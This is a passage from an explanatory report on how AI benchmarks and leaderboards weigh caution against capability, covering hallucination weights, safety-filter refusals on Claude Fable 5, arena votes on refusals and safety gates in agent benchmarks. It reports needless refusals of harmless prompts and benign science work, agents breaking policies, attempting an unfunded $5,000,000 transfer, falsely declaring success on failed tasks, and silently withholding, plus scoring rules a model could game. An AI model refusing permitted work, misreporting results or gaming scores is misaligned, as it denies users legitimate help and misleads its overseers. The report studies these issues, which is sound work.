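| Version 4.1 (8% and 4%) | +1.24 |
| Version 5.0 (10% and 5%) | +1.55 |
| Accuracy only, at 15% | −0.60 |

If the composite score had left out the non-hallucination component, the developer's two-fifths reduction in false statements would have lowered the model's score. The drop would have been a full point with the loss on HLE-Diamond counted.

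So the current index rewards caution on factual questions, even when many of the withheld answers would have been right. If about 15 of the 20 answers withdrawn per 100 questions had been right, the model's index score would have stayed roughly the same, while its net score would have fallen from 14 to 4. A developer who optimised for this part of the index could therefore end up with a model that abstained on many questions it could have answered.

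However, the reward applies to only a small part of the index. Seven other evaluations make up 75% of the total, and none of them gives credit for admitting uncertainty. If the model also became more hesitant on those and lost an average of just over 1.5 points on each, the remaining gain of 1.15 would disappear. A low hallucination rate can add at most 5 points to a model's score. Gemini 4 Argon earned 4.8 of them with a rate of 4%, but it still finished 8 points behind the leader in the launch ranking.

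### Indices for particular professions

Artificial Analysis also publishes indices for individual professions, based on how often the work calls for each ability. In September 2026, non-hallucination had a weight of 10% in the legal and healthcare indices and 5% in the finance index. It had no weight in the indices for strategy and operations, engineering, and economics.

A weight of 10% in law is twice the weight in the main index, but it doesn't make guessing less attractive, because knowledge has a weight of 35%. One point of legal knowledge pays for 3.5 points of non-hallucination, compared with 2 in the main index. If the knowledge component counts only correct answers, as its description as "recall" suggests, a model with the same accuracy and hallucination rate as Claude Opus 4.5 would break even at these confidence levels:

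| Index | Knowledge weight | Non-hallucination weight | Break-even confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, version 5.0 | 10% | 5% | 64% |
| Healthcare | 30% | 10% | 47% |
| Legal | 35% | 10% | 41% |
| Finance | 30% | 5% | 26% |
| Engineering | 35% | 0% | 0% |

A model would therefore have more reason to guess in the legal index than in the general one, even though the legal component's description mentions invented cases and statutes. Weighting abilities by how often people use them describes a job reasonably well, but it doesn't account for how much harm a mistake does. A lawyer may look up hundreds of facts for every citation in a court filing, and one invented citation could do more damage than all the failed lookups. Lonkar recommends setting weights according to the consequences in a particular workflow, and fixing them before anyone sees the results.

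### Composites that estimate a single ability

Some composites have no weights set by hand. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes one such composite, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which scores models on an open-ended scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the results of models that took overlapping sets of tests. According to Lin and Lin, the method uses the scores to estimate each model's capability, each benchmark's difficulty, and each benchmark's discrimination, which is how sharply its scores rise as capability increases.

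Vyas's *LLM benchmarks* counts 37 benchmarks in the index, covering knowledge, reasoning, coding and agentic tasks. The index has no separate weight for caution, so a model could get credit for abstaining only if one of the benchmarks gave it. On any benchmark that counts only correct answers, the model in the earlier example would lose 4 points and gain nothing. The effect on its final score would depend on the fitted curves, because index points don't correspond to a fixed number of percentage points of accuracy.

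Adding a hallucination measure to an index like this might have little effect. The method uses a single ability to explain the results on all the benchmarks, so a measure that is only loosely related to the others tends to get a low discrimination and have little influence on the scores. Hallucination seems to be such a measure, since Jackson and colleagues found that a high score on an earlier version of the Intelligence Index didn't reliably predict a low hallucination rate. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on that index but poorly on net score, while the older Llama 3.1 405B did the reverse. The Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis launched alongside version 5.0 to compare models released years apart, uses the same family of methods and may treat caution similarly.

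A hand-set weight of 5% is debatable, but readers can see it and calculate its effect on the score. The weights in a fitted index come from a statistical model, and caution can get a low weight simply because it varies independently of capability, even though that independence is a good reason for a buyer to want caution measured.

Most composites don't include caution, so their designers don't have to decide how to weigh it against capability. *Libra-Leaderboard* (2024) observed that most leaderboards concentrated on knowledge, reasoning and mathematics and gave comparatively little attention to safety. On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis announced a separate index in *Toward a safer future* (2026), launched the same day, that scores how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. None of the nine evaluations in version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index was designed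 to test this, so a model that reliably refuses harmful requests gets no credit for it there.

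## How leaderboards count a refusal made for safety

Safety refusals can also lower a model's score on the Intelligence Index and other leaderboards when a filter blocks a harmless test question because it resembles a dangerous request. The tester then has to decide how to score the blocked question. Many testers faced this decision at once in June 2026, because Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters that blocked a large share of the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity questions in standard tests.

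### Claude Fable 5's filters

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with extra filters and offered Mythos 5, without the relevant filters, to a small number of vetted partners. According to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), the fear was that open access to a model this capable could make it easier to carry out advanced cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Anthropic concludes in its *System Card* (2026) that the model falls short of the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but calls this judgment much less clear than it was for earlier models.

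The filters are classifiers, separate programs that flag requests on certain topics. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model, and the development of frontier AI. In Anthropic's apps, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests instead, and the app tells the user. Developers and most testers use the API, an interface for sending requests from their own software. The API refuses flagged requests unless the developer has turned on a fallback to Opus.

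The filters also stop harmless work. Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* warns that beneficial life sciences research and benign cybersecurity work can trigger them. Anthropic says in the system card that it prioritized the filters' coverage and robustness to launch sooner, and would work on their precision afterwards.

### Three ways to score a blocked question

Suppose the filters stop a share r of a test's questions. The model gets a share a of the remaining questions right, and the fallback model gets a share b of the blocked ones right. The tester can then report any of three scores:

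- The blended score, (1 − r)a + rb, credits the model with the fallback model's answers.
- The score with refusals as failures is (1 − r)a.
- The score on the questions the model answered itself is a.

Each of these scores suits a different purpose. The blended score describes what people get in Anthropic's apps. The score that counts refusals as failures describes what a developer gets from the API with the fallback turned off. The third score comes closest to measuring the model's own ability, but it covers only the questions the filters let through, which may be easier or harder than the rest. A model could also raise this score by refusing the questions it is most likely to get wrong.

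The blended score exceeds the score when refusals count as failures by rb, the points the fallback model earned. If the fallback model is good, the blended score can stay high even when the filters block a large part of the test.

Artificial Analysis (2026) chose the blended score, testing Fable 5 before launch with fallback to Opus 4.8 turned on. It reported 64.9 on the Intelligence Index, nearly 5 points ahead of any other laboratory's best model. Requests went to Opus 4.8 in about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. Anthropic had said that fallback occurs in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, so the index probably has a higher share of science questions than ordinary use.

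Fable 5 had a blended score of 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, more than 7 points ahead of second-place Opus 4.8. The filters stopped 9% of the questions. If Opus got those right at its usual rate of about 46%, it contributed about 4 of the 53 points. Counting refusals as failures would then lower Fable 5's score to about 49%, still in first place but only 3 points ahead.

The filters also blocked 9% of the questions on AA-Omniscience, where refusals could have the opposite effect. Without a fallback, a grader would presumably mark a blocked question as not attempted, which scores 0, while a wrong answer loses a point. If the model would have got most of the blocked questions wrong, the filter would raise its net score. By blocking hard questions, the filter would also make the model look as if it knew the limits of its knowledge.

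### Results with and without the fallback

Vals AI, another independent testing company, published one set of scores with a fallback model for refusals and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the API refused biology and cybersecurity questions so often that the company ran the tests with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, compares the two sets. Counting refusals as failures hardly changed Fable 5's score on the overall Vals Index, which fell from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, its score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and it dropped from second place to 94th.

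Opus 4.8 must therefore have correctly answered almost 38% of the GPQA questions. If it was right about nine times in ten, the filters blocked about two questions in five. Since GPQA questions have four options, even random guesses on the blocked questions would have added about 10 points to the lower score.

Vals AI repeated the exercise for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the number of tasks that needed a fallback on two of the tests, which is enough to calculate the third score. The table adds Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks.

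| Test | Model | Tasks with fallback | Blended | Refusals as failures | Model's own tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vals Index | Fable 5 | – | 75.14% | 74.92% | – |
| GPQA Diamond | Fable 5 | – | 93.18% | 55.56% | – |
| Agents' Last Exam | Fable 5 | About 35% | 22.0% | – | 22.8% |
| Vals Index | Fable 5.1 | – | 67.87% | 66.85% | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Fable 5.1 | 23 of 267 | 85.02% | 79.03% | 86.5% |
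| SRE Bench | Fable 5.1 | 195 of 262 | 22.90% | 10.69% | 41.8% |

SRE Bench tests site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. The filters triggered in 195 of its 262 tasks. Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone, and 32 of the 195 with a fallback ended in success. Its score is 23% if all successes count, 11% if every task with a fallback counts as a failure, and 42% if those tasks are excluded. Without filters, Fable 5.1 might not have solved 42% of all the tasks, because the 195 may have been harder.

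Agents' Last Exam deals with this problem by comparing models on the same subset of tasks. The test covers 55 sub-industries, according to Snorkel AI, which helps fund it. On the tasks that Fable 5 completed without a fallback, it passed 22.8%, compared with 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. On tasks that the filters diverted to Opus, the pass rate was 17.6%. Over all tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.0% and GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%. Weighting Fable 5's two pass rates with 35% of tasks diverted would give 21.0%, so the published total must have been calculated slightly differently.

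Anthropic could make a cleaner comparison than any outsider because it could run the same model with and without the filters. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of computer tasks, the model scored 88.0% without the filters (Mythos 5) and 84.3% with them (Fable 5), with 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts falling back to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 alone scored 82.7%. Even with the fallback, the filters removed more than half of the new model's advantage over Opus 4.8, although some of the difference could be chance.

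For other tests, Anthropic published no Fable 5 score. In ProgramBench, a model must rebuild a program from its compiled form. The cybersecurity filters block such tasks, so the system card gives only the Mythos 5 result. It also gives only the Mythos 5 result for Humanity's Last Exam. The card labels these results clearly, but they describe a version that most customers can't use.

Artificial Analysis (2026) again published a blended score for Fable 5.1, this time of 66. It reported that fallback models served about 4% of the output tokens (the pieces of text that a model produces). The June figure was 8%, but that was a share of tasks, which vary widely in length. A blocked science question may need only a short answer, while a coding task can run to many thousands of tokens. The two figures therefore don't show that the filters had become half as strict.

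### Why the overall index barely moved

In the Vals AI results, GPQA fell by 37.6 points and the Vals Index by only 0.22. Even if GPQA caused the index's entire fall, its weight in the index could be no more than about 0.6%, if the index included the test at all. This suggests that a biologist who looked only at the index would have missed the fall in GPQA because the index measured other kinds of work, rather than because averaging hid it.

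Averaging hid part of a fall in results from the data company Mercor. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 for a time, then re-released it with added safeguards. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports the new version's scores on APEX-SWE, a software engineering test with two parts. The score for connecting systems fell from 61.33% to 59.33%, and the score for diagnosing faults from data that running software produces fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. The overall score fell by about 11 points to 54.8%, but the loss for a customer who needed the model for diagnosis was almost twice as large. Fable 5 remained in first place, 9.5 points ahead of Opus 4.8.

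In biology, the refusals could leave too few answers to score. LatchBio ran Fable 5.1 through 10,552 attempts at tasks in areas such as genomics, drug development and biosecurity. The model answered only 7 of the 100 tasks in a benchmark called TxBench-PP, and it refused every long task in the suite. Some refusals concerned pathogens, which pose an obvious risk, but others concerned work whose risk is less clear, such as assessing how genetic variants affect a patient's response to a drug. LatchBio saw signs of better reasoning than in Claude Opus 5, but found the improvement hard to measure because the two models had completed such different sets of tasks.

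Not every security test triggers the filters. Endor Labs, a software security company, tested Fable 5 on 200 vulnerability-fixing tasks and found no safety refusals. The refusal rate on one benchmark therefore doesn't reliably predict the rate on another, even in the same field.

### What testing software records

*Fallbacks*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that Inspect, the institute's widely used program for running AI evaluations, scores a refusal like any other response by default. The score is typically zero, which makes the refusal "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". A tester who hasn't thought about refusals will therefore usually count them as failures without knowing it.

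Inspect offers two ways to avoid this. One setting raises an error whenever a model refuses and records the reason the developer gives, such as "cyber" or "bio". The first refusal stops the whole evaluation unless the tester also sets Inspect to continue after errors. The other setting turns on a fallback model, and Inspect then records which model produced each response so that the tester can find every task that involved a fallback.

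With that record, a tester can calculate all three scores from a single run. The blended score includes all the tasks, the second counts tasks with a fallback as failures, and the third leaves those tasks out. Publishing all three would add almost nothing to the cost of the test.

Recording which model did the work matters most for agents, which may work for a long time before a filter triggers. After a fallback, Anthropic's system can send later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model, so that model may do the rest of a task after one flagged step. In LatchBio's tests outside biosecurity, most refusals came after the model had started its analysis. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the switch to Opus 4.8 appeared only in a separate log entry, so testers who didn't search the logs could have credited Fable 5 with Opus's work.

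The refusal rate can also depend on the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. On one of LatchBio's benchmarks, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in one harness and 16.8% in another. If refusals count as failures, a gap that large could easily change a model's rank, even though the model and the questions are the same.

### Refusals in human votes

Each voter in an arena decides how to judge a refusal, so arenas have no rule for scoring one. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, measured how voters judged refusals in Chatbot Arena, where users pick the better of two responses to the same prompt or declare a tie.

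Pasch used 49,938 comparisons in which the user sent a single prompt. Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand and then trained a classifier to label the rest. The classifier matched the hand labels on 88% of the examples held back for testing. The labels distinguish ethical refusals, which cite safety, law or morality, from technical refusals (including some abstentions), where the model lacks the information or ability to answer.

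| Response | Share of responses | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Pasch found that an ethical refusal lowered a model's chance of winning the vote by 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21, after adjusting for the competing models, response length and other factors.

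Many of the ethical refusals may have been needless. Seventy percent of the prompts that led to them passed without a flag from OpenAI's moderation tool, which Pasch used to judge how sensitive the prompts were. These included jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Voters chose the refusal 11% of the time when the tool had flagged the prompt and 7% when it hadn't. The figure was 15–17% for prompts about hate or illegal activity, but even there, refusals lost at least twice as often as they won. Longer refusals did better than short ones, perhaps because they gave reasons or suggested alternatives.

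The effect on a model's rank depends on how often it refuses. With a tie counted as half a win, normal answers averaged about 0.515 points per comparison and ethical refusals about 0.285. A model that refused one prompt in ten would therefore lose about 16 Elo points compared with an otherwise identical model that never refused. At the average rate in Pasch's data, the loss would be about 4 points, which could separate two closely matched models but wouldn't lower a strong model's rank much.

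People who vote in an arena may not be typical users, as Pasch acknowledges, and their votes have no consequences for them. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, instead examined whether people kept talking to a chatbot after it refused. Partly because its responses involve some randomness, a model may refuse one prompt and answer a nearly identical one. Kireyev used these differences to estimate the effect of refusals in chat logs from 15 models. For about half of the models with enough data for a precise estimate, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. For the others there was no clear effect. The drop was largest for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. Among newer models, refusals by GPT-4o also made users less likely to continue, while those by GPT-4.1-mini had almost no effect. The estimates assume that nothing else about the prompts explains the difference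 in whether users continued, which Kireyev could test only indirectly.

Refusals can also affect which laboratories' models people choose. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used arena votes to model competition between laboratories. They found that proprietary models gave better responses but refused more often, which allowed weaker open models to compete for users with risky prompts.

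Voters may prefer a false answer to none. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports an experiment in which people were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with hallucinations, and least satisfied with refusals. Explaining the refusal helped, but average satisfaction remained slightly lower than for a system that never refused. Binary grading similarly favours made-up answers.

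User ratings also seem to be a poor way to tell justified refusals from needless ones. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), the way a model responded explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people rated the response, while whether the user's motive was benign explained 0.04%.

Some leaderboards replace human voters with language models, which tend to rate ethical refusals higher. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, had two models judge the same pairs of responses as human voters. Ethical refusals won 31% of the time with GPT-4o as the judge and 27% with Llama 3 70B, compared with 8% among human voters. Part of the gap arises because the models declared far fewer ties. Ethical refusals lost about as often with GPT-4o (50%) as with human voters (51%), so nearly all the missing ties became wins. For normal answers, the missing ties became wins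 and losses in roughly equal numbers. GPT-4o did not favour technical refusals in this way once Pasch adjusted for length and other differences. An operator who switched from human voters to an AI judge could therefore raise a cautious model's rank without changing any written rule.

### What harmless questions can show about a filter

The case for counting refusals as failures is that users lose what a filter blocks. A geneticist whose request is blocked gains nothing from the model's ability to answer it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* similarly argues that testers should report what developers can count on in practice as well as a model's peak score.

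A score that counts refusals as failures does not separate a model's refusal policy from its ability. Fable 5's 55.56% on GPQA suggests that the model is weak at science, but Mythos 5, the same model without the relevant filters, scored 94.1% in Anthropic's tests. If buyers relied on the lower figure, Anthropic could gain almost 40 points by removing a safeguard, and the higher score would not show that the safeguard was gone.

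GPQA and similar tests give a safety filter no dangerous requests to stop, so they can measure its cost but not its benefit.

The trade-off resembles the one behind the break-even confidence. Suppose a share d of the requests on some topic are dangerous. Let B be the benefit of answering a harmless request, and H the harm that refusing a dangerous one prevents. A filter that blocks the whole topic does more good than harm if dH > (1 − d)B, or

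d > B / (B + H)

If refusing a dangerous request prevents 10,000 times as much harm as refusing a harmless one loses in benefit, blocking the topic is worthwhile when more than about one request in 10,000 is dangerous. Only harm that the refusal prevents counts, so the amount is small if the person can easily find the same help elsewhere. On a test of harmless questions, no request is dangerous, so blocking is never worthwhile by this measure, however much harm refusing a dangerous request would prevent.

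Such a test can still show which of two filters is more precise, if a separate test has found them equally good at stopping dangerous requests. It can also show how much a fallback helps. With a fallback, a harmless user loses only the difference between two models' answers, which makes B much smaller. On GPQA, Fable 5 with its fallback scored 93.18% at Vals AI, less than 1 point below Anthropic's own result for Mythos 5. The two testers' methods may have differed, but the filters seem to have lowered the score very little with the fallback on and by nearly 40 points with it off.

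## All-or-nothing safety conditions in agent benchmarks

When a tester averages a score for an agent's work with a score for its safety, good work can make up for damage done along the way, such as emailing a customer list to the wrong person. A gate prevents this within a task by setting the task's score to zero if the agent breaks a stated condition:

task score = credit for the work × (1 if the agent broke no condition, 0 if it did)

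Suppose an agent earns 90 out of 100 for its work but 0 for safety. If work counts for 80% of the score and safety for 20%, the weighted average is 72. An all-or-nothing safety condition would reduce the score to 0.

### AutomationBench-AA

The office tasks in AutomationBench-AA come from Zapier, a company that sells workflow automation. In one public example, a Zoom meeting conflicts with a calendar event. The agent has to find the company's priority policy in a spreadsheet, mark the lower-priority meeting as rescheduled, and post a summary on Slack. A program then checks the state of the simulated apps.

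Some of the checks in *AutomationBench* test that unwanted actions did not happen. Shepard and Salimans (2026) explain that these checks stop an agent from passing by brute force, such as by emailing everyone in the company to reach one recipient. The benchmark's original version gives no partial credit, and the best model in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 9.9% of tasks.

Artificial Analysis scores the tasks differently. It divides Zapier's nearly 12,000 checks into objectives and guardrails. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a task scores zero if the agent breaks any guardrail. Otherwise, the score is the share of objectives the agent completed.

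Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) reports that, at the launch in July, Claude Fable 5 completed 73% of objectives but scored 48.6%. Every model broke rules, with averages ranging from 0.46 violations per task for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 1.26 for Qwen3.7 Plus. Newer models do much better. Artificial Analysis' current results page, *AutomationBench-AA*, ranks Google's Gemini 4 Neon first, with a score of 79.3% and 94% of objectives completed.

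The models with the fewest violations on that page are small ones, such as Gemma 3 27B, which averages 0.00 violations per task. They probably break few rules because they get little done. The gated score does not reward this, since an agent that completes no objectives scores zero even if it breaks no rules.

### ST-WebAgentBench

Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2026), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, apply a gate to agents that work in a web browser. Their 375 tasks use three business applications and come with 3,057 policies, such as asking the user before deleting a record or never inventing missing data. Their main measure, completion under policy, is

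CuP = (1/T) × Σ Cₜ × 1[Vₜ = 0]

where T is the number of tasks, Cₜ is 1 if the agent completes task t and 0 otherwise, and Vₜ is the number of policy violations in that task. The bracket equals 1 if there were no violations and 0 if there were any.

Levy and colleagues tested three publicly available agents, all running on GPT-4o. The table puts their results next to those from AutomationBench-AA.

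| Benchmark | Agent or model | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench-AA | Claude Fable 5 | 73% | 48.6% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Gemini 4 Neon | 94% | 79.3% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | AgentWorkflowMemory | 33.8% | 20.0% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | WorkArena-Legacy | 26.0% | 15.0% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | WebVoyager | 12.8% | 10.3% |

On average, the three web agents completed 24.3% of tasks, but only 15.0% without breaking a policy. WebVoyager's score fell the least when policy violations counted as failures, which Levy and colleagues attribute to the agent rarely getting far enough for the policies to apply.

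These figures overstate the agents' reliability because a task counts as a success if any of three attempts succeeds, even if the other two involve violations. When all three attempts had to be complete and free of violations, the success rates were 5%, 3% and 2%.

An all-or-nothing condition also becomes harder to meet as the number of policies grows. Completion under policy fell from 18.2% on tasks with one active policy to 7.1% on tasks with five or more, while ordinary completion hardly changed. Some of that fall occurs simply because an agent with more rules to follow has more chances to break one.

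Agents also struggle to be both correct and safe in tests without an all-or-nothing safety condition. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) tested three agents on 12 realistic tasks in which they could leak data, and none was both fully correct and fully safe across all the tasks.

### Harvey LAB-AA

Gates can also apply to false statements. In May 2026, Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, released an open-source benchmark of legal work. Each task gives the agent an instruction and a client's documents, and asks for work that a lawyer could review (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026, *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark*). LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* describes a task in which the agent reviews contracts for a $458 million acquisition and gets credit only if it meets all 57 criteria in the rubric.

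Artificial Analysis runs its own version, Harvey LAB-AA, on 120 private tasks. Three language models grade each piece of work, and the task's score is the share of models that judge it to meet every criterion. Version 1.1 added a check for hallucinations. One model lists claims that contradict the client's documents or have no basis in them, and a second model re-examines each claim and can dismiss it. The task scores zero if any material hallucination remains, but minor ones don't affect the score.

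These are some of the results from Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*:

| Model | Developer | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Gated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | OpenAI | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full | Meta | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
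| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

Muse Spark 1.3 met more criteria than any other model in the top 15, but came tenth on the gated score. The gate probably accounts for much of that difference, but this can't be confirmed from the table because the gated score also requires the work to meet every criterion. Astra for Law had about four material hallucinations in 120 tasks, so the gate can have lowered its score by only a few points. The requirement to meet every criterion must therefore explain nearly all of its drop from 94.4% to 20.8%.

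### Why a floor of zero leaves risk free

A gate takes away the credit for work done unsafely, but the agent can't score less than zero. If declining the task also scores zero, trying it can't lower the agent's score.

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of completing a task cleanly, a 60% chance of breaking a rule and a 30% chance of failing harmlessly. Most people would want it to decline. Under a gate, trying scores 0.10 on average and declining scores 0, so trying maximizes its expected score. Binary grading creates the same problem by scoring wrong answers no lower than abstentions.

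| Scoring rule | Average score for trying | Score for declining |
|---|---|---|
| Gate only | 0.10 | 0 |
| Gate, with 1 point deducted for a violation | −0.50 | 0 |
| Gate, with 0.25 points for a justified decline | 0.10 | 0.25 |

In this example, declining scores better than trying if the benchmark either deducts more than 1/6 of a point for a violation or gives more than 0.10 points for declining. With a deduction, trying scores s − Kv on average, where s is the chance of a clean success, v is the chance of a violation and K is the deduction.

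Levy and colleagues consider it a strength that completion under policy penalises excessive caution as well as recklessness. But both score zero, although they differ greatly in the harm they do. Harvey LAB-AA has the same weakness, since an abandoned task and one with a material hallucination both score zero. The original AutomationBench also gives no credit for honestly reporting failure, because its program checks only the apps. Opus 4.7 wrongly declared success in 72% of its failed tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 91%, but they would still have scored zero on those tasks if they had admitted failure.

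A safety gate can change which method an agent should use for a task. Suppose a quick method finishes 80% of the time but breaks a rule in half of those cases, while a slower one finishes 60% of the time and never breaks a rule. The quick method scores higher on completion alone, 80% to 60%. With a gate that gives no credit when a rule is broken, the slower method scores higher, 60% to 40%.

Partial credit can also make an agent more careful, because it then has credit to lose. Suppose an agent on AutomationBench-AA has cleanly completed three-quarters of its objectives, and the rest depend on one risky step with the same odds as before. Stopping earns 0.75, while trying the step earns an average of 0.325 (a 10% chance of 1, a 60% chance of 0 and a 30% chance of 0.75). Under the original all-or-nothing rule, stopping would earn 0, so the agent should take the risk. Even with partial credit,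 an agent that has already broken one guardrail loses no more credit by breaking others.

### Testing both acting and holding back

If a benchmark gives credit for declining, an agent could collect it by declining everything, so a tester needs to know when declining is right. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with paired tasks. In one version, the agent should do the task. The other version has a single change that makes going ahead wrong, such as a contradictory instruction, a missing tool or a warning in a file, and the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. Liu and colleagues call all of this abstention, though it covers more than being unsure of an answer.

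The benchmark has 263 pairs in 42 simulated environments, and an agent earns credit for a pair only if it gets both versions right. An agent that always acts scores zero, as does one that always declines. An agent that ignores the content and acts at random with probability q gets both versions right with probability q(1 − q), which is at most 25%.

For tasks that change something, such as sending an email, the tester checks the log of the agent's actions, and a language model judges whether the agent declined in its final message. The agent passes only if both the log and the message are right. For tasks that only ask for a report, the result depends on the message alone.

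Liu and colleagues tested 17 models. The table gives seven of them.

| Model | Acted when it should | Held back when it should | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.1% | 66.4% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.4% | 61.1% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.9% | 52.0% | 33.4% |
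| GPT-4o | 82.1% | 44.2% | 33.0% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

Gemini 3 Flash was best at acting when it should, but came 14th overall. The top two models were effectively tied despite behaving very differently. Opus 4.7 was the only one of the 17 models that did better at holding back than at acting. Being good at tasks didn't make a model good at declining them. Within each model, success on one version of a pair had almost no relation to success on the other (average correlation −0.10).

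In scenarios where the problem came to light only during the work, 74% of failures to hold back came after the agent had received the relevant information from a tool.

Simple instructions to be careful helped some models and hurt another. A strongly worded paragraph of these instructions raised Gemini 3 Flash's score on pairs from 40.1% to 62.9%. With the same paragraph, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly held back more often, in 92.9% of cases, but its score on pairs fell from 59.1% to 51.2% because it also declined many tasks it should have done. Its score would have risen on a test with only dangerous tasks.

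### Silent withholding

In 17.8% of the runs where an agent should have held back, it took no harmful action but also never said it was declining. Liu and colleagues count this as a failure because the user learns nothing from it. A user who asked the agent to make a payment, for example, might assume it went through.

The ranking depends on how much credit silent withholding receives. Giving it full credit raises Kimi K2.5's score by 24.1 points and lowers the rank correlation with the headline ranking to 0.809. Claude Opus 4.7, which rarely withholds silently, would drop from a tie for first place to fifth. With half credit, the rank correlation is 0.958 and the order stays almost the same.

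Full credit for a silent agent would probably be too generous. Kimi K2.5 also failed to complete many tasks that it should have done, and its completion rate on such tasks was 17.1 points higher in a different harness, so some of its silence may have been stalling rather than restraint. But half credit would at least distinguish a silent agent from one that did the damage, which a zero does not.

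### Small faults, noisy checks and averages

An all-or-nothing safety condition penalizes minor and serious violations equally. On AutomationBench-AA, an agent that breaks one guardrail gets no credit for the task, whether it posted a message in the wrong channel or overwrote a customer's record. Harvey LAB-AA partly avoids this by separating material hallucinations from minor ones, but a judge then has to decide which are material, and that decision about a single claim can change a task's score from 1 to 0.

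The definition of a violation matters just as much. Harvey LAB-AA's check compares the work only with the client's documents and doesn't cover citations to case law or statutes. This check can therefore make an agent fail the whole task for inventing a contract clause, but not for inventing a court decision.

Checks of the final state can miss dangerous attempts. In one AgentAbstain task, three models tried to send $5,000,000 from a personal account that held less than $5,000. The transfers failed for lack of funds, so the balance never changed, and a check of the balance alone would have missed the attempts recorded in the log of the agents' actions.

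False alarms also do more damage under a gate than in an average, because a single one costs the entire task. If each of n checks has an independent chance e of wrongly reporting a violation, a faultless agent loses the task with probability

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

ST-WebAgentBench has about eight policies per task. Suppose the check for each policy wrongly reported a violation 1% of the time. A faultless agent would then lose credit for about 8% of its tasks, and for about 17% on the hardest set, which averages 18.6 policies per task. Some of the benchmark's checks could plausibly make such errors. For example, a program decides whether an agent asked for permission by measuring how closely its message resembles a required template, so an agent that asked in unusual words might fail.

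Random errors partly cancel out over many tasks. When Liu and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 three times, 16.2% of its results on tasks it should have declined changed between runs, but its overall score on pairs varied by only 2.5 points. Errors won't cancel out if a check consistently misgrades one model because of its style.

A safety gate removes credit only for the task in which an agent breaks a rule. Suppose one agent completes 80 of 100 tasks cleanly and breaks a rule in the other 20, while another completes 70 cleanly and declines 30. The first agent scores higher, 80 to 70, because its violations don't reduce its score on other tasks. The gate has even less effect on a composite score. AutomationBench-AA makes up 5% of the Intelligence Index, so its gate lowers Gemini 4 Neon's total by only about 0.7 points.

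A tester could instead apply a gate to the whole ranking, in line with Lonkar's proposal to rank only systems that meet a minimum standard. The gate might exclude any system that commits violations in more than 5% of tasks. On AutomationBench-AA, this would exclude even the current leader, Gemini 4 Neon, whose gated score is nearly 15 points below its score for objectives completed. No task can lose more than its full credit, so if both scores weight every task equally, the model broke a guardrail in at least about 14% of tasks.

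## Reporting caution and capability as separate numbers

A tester can also publish caution and capability as separate numbers and never combine them. Readers can then rule out a model, without choosing any weights, if another model does at least as well on every measure.

### Dominance and the Pareto frontier

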